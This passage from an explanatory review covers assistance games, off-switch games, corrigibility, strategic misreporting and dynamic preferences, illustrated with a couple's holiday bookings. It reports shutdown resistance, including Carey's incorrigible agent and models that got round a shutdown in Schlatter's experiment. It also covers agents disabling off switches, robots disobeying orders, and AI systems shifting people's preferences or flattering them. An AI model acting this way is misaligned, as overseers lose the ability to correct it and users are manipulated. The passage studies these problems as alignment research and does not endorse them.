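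Payments solve the problem by using money as the common scale, but Fickinger and colleagues point out that it's hard to infer utility from what people are willing to pay, especially when some are richer than others. If $100 means much less to Ana than to Ben, she can report honestly and still get the coast by paying for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions other payment schemes, such as peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, which can reward truthful opinions when nobody can check them directly. These may work for hired labellers who care mainly about their pay, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour may be happy to give up the bonus.

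The designer can also rely on people having single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of customers who misstate their location so that a company will build a facility closer to them. If everyone wants the facility as close as possible and the company builds it at the median reported location, nobody can gain by lying.

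Ana's and Ben's values happen to be single-peaked with the destinations ordered coast, mountains, city, so the assistant could add a fixed third vote for the mountains and book the median of the three votes. They would get the mountains, and neither could do better by lying. However, the assistant would still book the mountains if Ana valued them at only 2, even though the coast would then have the higher total. Someone who likes both the coast and the city but hates the mountains could also gain by lying under this rule. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that real reward functions are usually so simple.

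Finally, the assistant can check what people tell it. If Ana reports the mountains as 0, it can look for trips there that she booked for herself. Economists have studied systems that detect only large lies, and Fickinger and colleagues describe their collegial mechanism as a softer version of this. Such a check wouldn't protect Ben, though, because Ana only has to lower her report from 6 to just under 5.

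### Whether ordinary people do this

This may seem too calculating for a couple booking a holiday. Ana would have to know how the assistant combines the reports and roughly what Ben will say. She might also be ashamed to lie to him or afraid that he would find out.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, some by ignoring things they liked so that the platform wouldn't show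 them too many similar ones.

But these people were mostly trying to help an algorithm serve them better, and nobody else lost anything. The experiment shows that users think about how a system will use their behaviour, but it doesn't show that they would mislead it at another person's expense. It also qualifies the claim that a single principal has every reason to be honest, because if the assistant overreacts to each like, Ana may teach it better by hiding some of her likes.

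People may also exaggerate without a deliberate strategy. Yang and colleagues warn that a language model without an explicit rule for resolving conflicts may favour whoever words their request most assertively. Ana could learn from experience that "I really can't stand the mountains" works better than "I'd prefer the coast", without knowing why.

AI agents could make manipulation easier, because Ana's agent could work out the best lie for her. They aren't reliably good at it yet. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models under rules that match participants according to their stated preferences. Under the simpler Boston mechanism, some agents often did at least as well by misreporting as by telling the truth. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off, and the experiment couldn't show whether they had misunderstood the rule or overthought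 it.

### Lies and honest mistakes

People can misreport what they want by mistake. Ana might rate the mountains 0 because she remembers one rainy week there or misread the scale. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that labellers' honest answers also depend on how capable they think an AI agent is. Watching a single video of the agent's behaviour significantly changed which actions they preferred. Two people who want the same thing may disagree about whether a robot should take a steep path if only one of them expects the robot to fall.

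Mistakes and lies need different remedies. If Ana is mistaken, the assistant can give her better information or ask again. If she is lying, repeating the question will probably get the same answer, and telling her more about how the assistant decides may help her lie more effectively.

The most direct test is to change what the person can gain while keeping everything else the same. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this with AI agents that report confidence in their answers. It fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for a new report under different rewards. When reporting higher confidence made an agent more likely to be selected, reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, which served as a baseline for non-strategic variation. Rewarding accurate reports reduced the rise to 0.070, but about half of the eligible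 agents still inflated their confidence enough to cross the selection threshold.

The assistant could likewise ask Ana about the mountains when her answer affects only a solo trip. If her value rises from 0 to 6, she may have been lying, though she may also prefer to go there without Ben. The pattern of her answers is further evidence, because someone who overstates everything out of habit will inflate all her values, while a strategic person will mainly lower the option most likely to beat her favourite. It would also be suspicious if her answers changed just after she learned how the assistant adds them up.

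Tests for carelessness can miss people who misreport strategically. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to people who often prefer the worse model's answers. A strategic person can pass this test by answering honestly whenever her choice doesn't affect anything she cares about.

An assistant should be cautious about correcting reports on suspicion alone. If it raises Ana's 0 for the mountains to 6 because it thinks she is lying, it will book the mountains. If she really hates them, the couple get a week worth 5 in total instead of 10, and Ana bears all the harm even though she told the truth.

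## Acting while unsure what each person wants

However well the assistant questions Ana and Ben, it will still be unsure what each of them values when it has to book. It can act on its best guess, do nothing, or tell them its plan and wait for an answer. The argument for waiting is simplest when the agent serves one person, and most of the research starts with that setting.

### Assistance games

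An assistance game is a model in which a person and an agent act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a game proceeds.

1. Chance picks a starting state and a goal. The person sees the goal and the agent doesn't.
2. At each step, both choose an action. The person can base hers on the goal, while the agent can use only what has happened so far.
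3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and the goal.
4. The actions lead to a new state, and the game continues.

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. Once we fix how the person behaves, the agent's problem is a POMDP in which her goal is hidden. The agent therefore plans learning and acting together. For example, the assistant might watch Ana choose a flight before it looks for a hotel, or ask her a question, because what it learns will improve a later booking.

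An agent trained to win people's approval can sometimes get it by fooling them. In an assistance game, fooling Ana earns the agent no reward, because the reward depends on what she wants and not on how she rates the result.

### Why waiting can be better than acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when an agent will let a person stop it. The agent has one plan. It can carry out the plan without letting the person intervene, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

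Suppose the assistant works only for Ana and is considering booking her a non-refundable week at a spa. Compared with no booking, the week is equally likely to be worth +3 or -2 to her, and Ana knows which.

| The assistant | If the week is worth +3 | If the week is worth -2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | 3 | -2 | 0.5 |
| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets Ana decide | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

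Waiting is worth 1 more than booking, because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 2. More generally:

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance the plan is good × average benefit if it is good) and (chance the plan is bad × average harm if it is bad)

Here these are 1.5 and 1, so the gain is 1. The gain can't be negative if Ana decides correctly and waiting is free, and it is positive whenever the plan could turn out good or bad. It is again the value of asking a question, with Ana's decision as the answer. If the fare rose while she was deciding and the delay cost more than 1, the assistant should book at once.

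The gain exists only because Ana's refusal is evidence that the week is bad for her. If a faulty website cancelled half of all bookings at random, the expected value would be 0.25, and the assistant would do better to avoid it. An agent that treats a person's "no" like such a fault therefore has a reason to bypass that person.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt about where to go, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

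Ana is more reliable than a toddler but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she decides correctly with the same probability whether the week is good or bad. How reliable she needs to be depends on how confident the assistant already is.

| Assistant's confidence that the week is good | Value of booking | Value of waiting if Ana is always right | Ana must be right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
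| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 99.3% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a rule that requires only five statistics and covers any beliefs and any degree of irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the irrational people in that model choose whatever is worst for them. People usually make more mistakes when less is at stake, as the exponential choice model assumes. With a *β* of 1 and even odds, Ana would approve the good week 95% of the time and stop the bad one 88% of the time, so waiting would be worth 1.31. With a *β* of 0.2, waiting would be worth 0.57, still slightly more than booking. If *β* is below about 0.16, the assistant should book without asking.

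*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that the best robot follows every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot uses all the person's orders so far to estimate what they want, and sometimes disobeys the latest one. If Ana has asked for an aisle seat on nineteen flights and then clicks "window", such a robot might book the aisle.

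In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot gained more from its independence as it learned, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person was more erratic, the robot could eventually improve more on her orders, but it took longer to learn because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted. Milli and colleagues still recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now, because these results depend on the robot having the right model of the person.

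An agent may defer more if it is made less certain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it also becomes less useful. An assistant that ignored everything it knew about Ana would wait for her decision, but it would have no basis for choosing which of a hundred hotels to propose. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of options.

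### When the truth is missing from the agent's beliefs

Suppose Ana is afraid of cable cars and the only way up to the spa is a cable car. The assistant's model of her contains nothing about fear, so the assistant believes the week is worth either +3 or +1 to her. It expects booking to be worth 2. Waiting would also be worth 2 if Ana never made mistakes, and less if she did. The assistant therefore books without asking, and when she protests, it attributes her protest to a mistake.

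*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more dramatic example. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A risky plan is worth either 2 or -50 to the person, with equal chance, and a safe plan is worth 1. The agent normally has the correct reward function, but there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An agent with this error takes the risky plan whatever the person says, because its reward function values the plan at 2 or more. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the agent.

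A shutdown command that the agent can't overrule helps, because the person can then ask for the safe plan and shut the agent down if it starts the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the agent can find a route on which nobody can give the command. Giving the agent the option to shut itself down halfway doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to take it. If the designers reward the agent for shutting down, the working version shuts down too and achieves nothing.

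Carey concludes that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong, so an agent's willingness to stop should depend on one small component that engineers can verify rather than on all of its beliefs being right.

Designers can reduce the risk by including more of what the person might care about in the agent's model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little when its model lacks something the person cares about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant factors. Suppose three hotels score 1, 2 and 3 on both quiet and price, and Ana tells the robot to book the middle one. No weights on quiet and price make that hotel the single best choice, so a robot whose model includes only those two factors will never book it. Ana may want it because it is next door to her sister. Milli and colleagues suggest treating such a disagreement as a warning. A robot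 that uses one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always agree with a person's first order, so if it disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

So far Ana has known everything relevant to her decision, but an assistant that has read the small print may know more than she does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the agent's best choice can then be to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its aim.

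In their example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

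If the assistant always waits, she should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an average of 1.75. Running old code immediately risks a loss of 1 for a gain of 3, and she can now infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is modern.

If either the agent or the person knew everything the other knew, whether from the start or because the other had told them, that one could safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can defer less, rather than more, as the person learns more. A little communication can also reduce deference, because it makes new ways of dividing up the decisions worthwhile.

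Ana's assistant can usually avoid the problem by telling her what it has found. But she won't read forty pages of booking conditions, so the assistant will still know some things she doesn't.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The gain from waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. In the spa example, it falls from 1 at even odds to 0.02 when the assistant is 99% sure that the week is good. An objection called fully updated deference is based on this. An agent that is unsure about a person's objective has a reason to learn about it, but once the agent has learned all it can, it has no further reason to let her correct it.

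Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute to non-specialists. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The article's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it would value people's opinions on that, but not on whether they want paperclips.

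If an agent has really learned what Ana wants, it doesn't need her correction, because it will propose only weeks that are good for her. But an agent can also become certain of something false if the truth was never among the possibilities it considered, so the objection leads back to Carey's. Uncertainty makes an agent willing to accept correction only while its beliefs are roughly right, and designers wanted a way to correct it in case those beliefs were wrong.

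Another reply is that a well-designed agent should never become fully certain, since a person's behaviour fits several reward functions however long the agent watches. That is true, but not all of the remaining uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait for the person's decision. If two possible objectives would lead Ana to make the same decision, waiting for it won't help the agent tell them apart.

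Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the agent had another source, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

None of this is very worrying for a holiday assistant with a few dozen bookings to learn from, because it should remain unsure about a lot. The objection is stronger for an agent with vast amounts of data about people and enough power to ignore them.

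### Deference as a goal in its own right

A designer can also make the agent value deference directly. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an agent five separate goals in order of priority:

1. wait for the person's decision;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
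4. avoid actions with large or irreversible side effects;
5. do the task.

The weights on these goals differ enough that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait. Suppose Ana's assistant gets 10 points for waiting and loses 10 for acting alone, while the spa week can add or subtract at most 3. The assistant will wait even if it is 99% sure that the week is good and knows that Ana decides correctly only half the time. It therefore keeps deferring regardless of what either of them knows, even after it has learned everything.

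This can make the agent less useful. In the file example it would always wait, so the average would be 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, since it may wait for the person's decision and she may approve something harmful. The proof that the person benefits assumes she stops the agent whenever her information makes stopping the better choice, and that doing nothing isn't harmful on average. The designers also have to train the agent to measure all five goals accurately. If the errors are small, the chance that the agent violates one of the safety goals stays within a known limit.

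Benavoli and colleagues start from a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and reach a similar design. Thornley proved that an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get them to press it if it prefers the button pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose that the agent should prefer whichever outcome the person has asked for, and that this preference should take absolute priority over its task.

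Schlatter and colleagues ran an experiment on language models that had been told a shutdown was coming. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got round the shutdown to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over other instructions. The experiment shows that current models can fail to accept correction. It doesn't test the assistance game approach, because the developers hadn't designed these models as players in such a game.

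### Whose decision settles it

All of these models assume one person to defer to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave "adding a second human" to future work. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) instead adds a second agent, with one person supervising both. In some of its examples, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational, so conclusions about one agent and one person may not hold for larger groups.

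A hypothetical example shows how a second principal changes the problem. An assistant is considering a hiking week for Ana and Ben. It knows that one of them longs to hike and the other badly needs a rest, but not which. If Ana is the hiker, the week is worth +3 to her and -4 to Ben. If Ben is the hiker, it is worth -2 to Ana and +4 to him. The two cases are equally likely. Ana and Ben know which is true, and each would decide only in their own interest.

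| Who decides | Total if Ana is the hiker | Total if Ben is the hiker | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, which books | -1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ana | -1 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both must agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting Ana decide is worse than asking no one, even though she is perfectly rational and fully informed. When the assistant served only her, her approval meant that the plan served the assistant's objective. Now it means only that the plan is good for her, which in this example makes it bad for the couple. Ben's approval means that the plan is good for both him and the couple.

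So an assistant with several principals has to consider whose decision it is asking for and what that decision reveals about the others. Ana's answer does reveal what Ben needs. If she wants the hiking week, he must need the rest, so an assistant that did the opposite of what she asked would achieve an expected total of 1. But once she noticed, she would ask for the opposite of what she wants, and the expected total would fall back to -0.5. Ben has no reason to mislead the assistant, because following his honest answer gives him the best result in both cases.

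The problem goes away if Ana cares enough about Ben. When her caring factor for him is above 0.75, she will refuse the hiking week if he needs rest and approve it if he wants to hike, so her decision is as good as his. The assistant therefore needs to estimate how much she cares about him to determine when to let her decide for both of them.

The result also depends on the common scale. If Ben's values were half as large, the week would total 1 when Ana is the hiker and 0 when Ben is. Letting Ana decide would then be worth 0.5, and letting Ben decide would be worth 0. An assistant that doesn't know how to compare their values can't use this calculation to decide whom to follow.

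Nayebi's design has the same gap. It gives the agent a strong reason to wait for a person, but someone still has to specify which person. The proof of benefit requires a person who stops the agent when acting would be worse, and Ana would stop it only when acting would be worse for her.

Some reasons to let a person decide have nothing to do with information. If Ana is spending her own savings on a trip alone, the assistant should probably accept her choice even if it expects her to regret it. For a joint holiday, the couple could agree in advance that certain decisions need both partners' agreement. In this example, that rule gives a lower expected total than booking without asking, but it guarantees that neither partner gets a week they would have refused.

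### Choosing when nobody can answer

Sometimes the assistant can't wait. Suppose Ana and Ben are on a long flight and it has an hour to book their next stop. Its evidence suggests a 70% chance that they want a rest and a 30% chance that they want things to do. With new numbers for the couple's total:

| | If they want a rest | If they want things to do | Expected value | Worst case | Maximum regret |
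|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 | **7.6** | 2 | 4 |
| Mountains | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 5 | **2** |
| City | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 4 |
| Campsite | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 | 5 |

Three well-known rules give three different answers. An assistant that maximises expected value would choose the coast, but it would switch to the mountains if it thought the chance that they want a rest was below 60%. If that probability comes from a doubtful behaviour model, the assistant may not be able to tell whether it is above or below 60%.

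Choosing the option with the best worst case leads to the city. This rule needs no probabilities, but a very unlikely possibility can determine the choice. In the spa example, the rule would stop the assistant from ever booking without permission, even if the assistant were 99% sure that the week was good.

Minimising the maximum regret leads to the mountains, which are at most 2 worse than the best option. This method also needs no probabilities and often produces a reasonable compromise, but its choice can change when an irrelevant option is added. If a music festival is added that is worth 0 to a couple who want a rest and 10 to a couple who want things to do, the maximum regret is then 5 for the mountains and 4 for the city. The assistant would book the city instead, even though it would never book the festival.

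A more cautious approach is to act only on comparisons where all plausible utility functions agree. This rules out the campsite, since the mountains are better either way, but it doesn't choose among the other three. Its advantage is that the assistant can check each person separately. If Ana and Ben would each like a free upgrade to a room with a balcony under every plausible utility function, the assistant can accept it without putting their utilities on a common scale. The hiking week fails this test, because one of them would be worse off in either case.

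All three rules that avoid probabilities depend on which utility functions count as plausible. If the assistant treated it as plausible that Ben hates everything he chooses, it could almost never find agreement, and it would judge every option partly by preferences that nobody has. A designer who leaves out probabilities therefore still has to make assumptions about people.

### People and agents with incomplete preferences

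The agreement test also works for a person whose preferences have gaps, like Ana's between the rainy week by the sea and the dry one in Vienna. An assistant can represent this gap with a set of utility functions, some of which rank the sea higher and some Vienna. It prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks that option higher, so its preferences have the same gaps as hers.

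Benavoli and colleagues argue that an agent needs to do this if it is to keep accepting correction. If a developer makes Ana choose between options that are incomparable for her, she may pick the sea on Monday and Vienna on Tuesday. An agent that assumes complete preferences can't distinguish this from carelessness, so it will conclude that she is less rational than she is. It then has less reason to defer to her. If it decides from such answers that she is right only 55% of the time, it will book the spa week without asking, even though she knows whether she would enjoy it.

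The obvious remedy is to let the person answer "I can't compare them". The agent also has to be able to express its own doubts. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person makes mistakes, the agent will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility function. A system that outputs a single best estimate doesn't represent that uncertainty.

But where Ana has a gap, her decision reveals no preference, so the assistant learns nothing by waiting for it. The assistant can still leave the choice to her because the week is hers, or it can follow Ben's preference. If he prefers Vienna, booking it gives him what he wants without giving Ana anything she considers worse.

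### What computers can solve

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that finding the best pair of strategies in an assistance game is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. Until recently, researchers had solved only games with about twenty possible goals or fewer.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem, using a game based on Minecraft in which players build with blocks. The assistant can't see the person's plan for the house, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

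An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because its guesses early in training about where to put blocks were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

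The results also held with real people, who rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant responded to correction. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

The choice of behaviour model mattered here too. Simulated people who pursued the highest reward built much faster than real people and were poor predictors of their behaviour. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five volunteers. They also tried rewarding the standard assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

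This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal while helping with it. But the people had an exact plan in front of them, while Ana may not know what she wants until she sees the options. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human feedback in the usual way, because that method doesn't fit the game well. They suggest training language models in assistance games but leave this to future work.

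Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, solve a narrow class of games exactly. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either a shape that needs two more blocks at the side or a shape that needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose she wants both blocks at the side, and the robot initially assigns this a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. This move also suits the other shape, so a robot that assumes she is working as if alone raises the probability only to 33% and puts its own block on top. She has no way to get what she wants, because starting on top would also have spoiled the shape.

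In their method, the robot assumes that she chose her move to inform it. Someone who wanted one block in each place could have shown this by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants both blocks at the side. The robot then completes the right shape whatever it believed at first. Computation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

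The method works when every goal has a distinct signal that the person can give without any loss, and the guarantee holds only if she always chooses the best move. The example has only two goals, and the researchers tested it by calculation, not with people. A person who wants one block in each place but starts at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is still easier to steer because it responds more strongly to what she does.

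Free signals are also harder to trust when there are two principals. The robot can trust the person's block because both want the same shape, but Ana could use a free signal to mislead the assistant, just as she could with a questionnaire. Both methods assume that the person and the agent share one goal, so neither yet shows how an agent should act when Ana and Ben are signalling for different holidays.

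## Objectives that change, and agents that change them

Suppose Ben prefers the mountains to the coast and books them on nine of ten trips, then switches to preferring the coast and books it on nine of the next ten. If the assistant fits one fixed set of values to all twenty bookings, the exponential choice model will wrongly imply that he liked both places equally throughout, because he chose each ten times and the model ignores the order.

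Taking the order into account corrects that mistake but doesn't explain the switch. Ben may have found out that the coast is sunnier than he thought, or he may have had enough of the mountains for a while. He may have gone to the mountains only because it was cheap, in which case the assistant was wrong about him from the start. Or he may have come to love the sea. The bookings are the same in all four cases, but his objective has clearly changed only in the last.

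The reason Ben's bookings changed affects how the assistant should use the old data. If he has learned something about the weather, his new bookings are a better guide to what he wanted all along. If he is only tired of the mountains, his old taste may return. If his taste has changed, the old bookings are accurate evidence of a preference he no longer has. The assistant could ask him what he thinks of the earlier trips. He would probably say he chose badly if he had the facts wrong, but he could say he chose well at the time if his taste has changed.

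In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that existing methods of learning reward functions mix preferences with beliefs, moods and temporary appetites. They therefore define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from her at that moment. By that definition, her reward function may change when she finishes breakfast, even though few people would say her taste for breakfast has changed. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such changes as real, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate them from real ones in practice.

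### A separate reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by adding a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes everything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens. The agent's actions can change the world, her cognitive state or both. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

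Each reward function also evaluates what the agent does when the person is in a different cognitive state. Ben can therefore object today to a plan he would later enjoy. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to his original views.

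| At each step, the system | Value to the original Bob | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | -100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | -100 | 100 |

If Bob starts with his original views and the system acts three times, the better policy depends on whose judgment counts.

| Whose judgment counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 30 | -300 |
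| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the middle row, the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of -100 because the original Bob hates it, and the next two give 100 each. With only two steps, the system would get a total of 0 for showing him the theories and 20 for doing nothing, so it would do nothing. With three or more steps, showing them gives the higher total, so the system converts him.

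Each of the three rows resembles an existing training method. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses the judgment of the current Bob, since he is the one clicking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its usual form, is closer to the last row, because people rate an answer after reading it. Learning a person's reward function once and then training an agent on it resembles the first row. Carroll and colleagues describe these matches as approximate, and the developers may not have meant to choose between a person's selves.

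### Choosing between earlier, current and later selves

An agent that optimizes only the original reward function gains nothing from making Bob easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts serving him, it will try to keep him one, and if he recovers it will convert him again.

The agent may also change a person to give him what he originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could persuade him to. He would hate being a poet once he became one. An assistant that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then rate that life at −10 per step.

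They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. One judges the agent by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows for natural change, but it gives the agent no reason to help the person develop better preferences than those, and the agent can still push Derek into poetry. Another makes the agent look only one step ahead, which removes its incentive to shape future preferences but creates other reasons to influence people. Such an agent would still choose clickbait, which gets a good response now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid this.

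A designer could instead decide which of a person's selves the agent should follow, but the numbers alone don't determine the right choice. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people would side with the original Bob but the later Diana. A rule based only on the numbers can't do that, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

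Here the agent knows every reward function the person might have and exactly how its actions would change them, but it still doesn't know which to follow. This difficulty differs from the earlier problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if each of the person's possible selves considers it at least as good as having the agent do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that is Pareto optimal for those selves. This rule protects Bob, but it also stops Diana's trainer from ever nudging her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

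### Moving one person's tastes towards the other's

An agent that serves several people has a further reason to change what they want. Suppose Ana and Ben start with their original values, and five holidays on the coast would raise the sea's value to Ben from 0 to 8.

| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with Ben's original tastes | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Total after Ben comes to like the sea | 18 | 11 | 6 |

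An assistant that adds up the couple's current values loses 1 on each of the first five trips by booking the coast instead of the mountains, then gains 7 on every trip after that. After six trips, the coast is ahead by 68 to 66. The assistant will change Ben without being told to if it searches for the plan with the highest total and has a roughly correct model of how he reacts to holidays.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for one person with two possible reward functions, where the agent can cause a permanent change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent that counts current rewards and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The couple's total meets the condition on reward, since 18 is more than 11.

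An agent can gain by making a principal easier to please, and when it serves two, it can also gain by making them want the same thing, because it then no longer has to compromise. If no value can exceed 10, the highest possible total is 20, reached when Ana and Ben both value the same place at 10. The assistant would tend to influence whichever of them is easier to change. It could also leave their holiday tastes alone and make Ana care more about Ben. In the earlier example, a caring factor of 0.5 raised the total for the mountains from 11 to 13.5.

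Ben may not be worse off. By his original tastes he loses 5 on every trip to the coast, but by his new ones he gets 8 instead of 5. People often acquire tastes from their partners, and most don't regret it. But if Ana took Ben to the coast every year, he would know that she wanted to go there, whereas he would expect the assistant to look after his wishes as well as hers.

Ana and the later Ben approve of the plan, but the unanimity rule would forbid it because the original Ben objects. The rule also becomes stricter with each additional principal. If Ana and Ben each have two possible selves, any one of the four can block a plan.

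Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover a group by treating its combined preferences as a single reward function that changes. For Ana and Ben, this would hide whose preferences changed. The coast's total rises from 10 to 18 whether Ben comes to like the sea or Ana comes to like it even more, but only in the first case do Ben's preferences move closer to Ana's.

The evidence that real systems change what people want is weaker than the argument that they have an incentive to. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter people or agree with them. Both fit the model's predictions and show that systems trained on people's reactions can find easy ways to get a good reaction. But someone may click on a misleading headline without any change in what she wants.

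The video experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to showing a shift in what people approve of, but the video probably changed their beliefs about the agent rather than what they wanted. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a system trained on their feedback or to one that wasn't, then compare the choices they later made without either system.

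### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

If an agent can't tell which of a person's objectives it will have to serve later, it can at least avoid actions that would stop it from serving some of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose a method for this, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency*. They developed it for reward functions that a designer misspecified and will correct later, but it applies just as well when a person changes her mind.

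The designer gives the agent its main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones, which may have nothing to do with the task. The agent then calculates how much each action would change its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing at that step:

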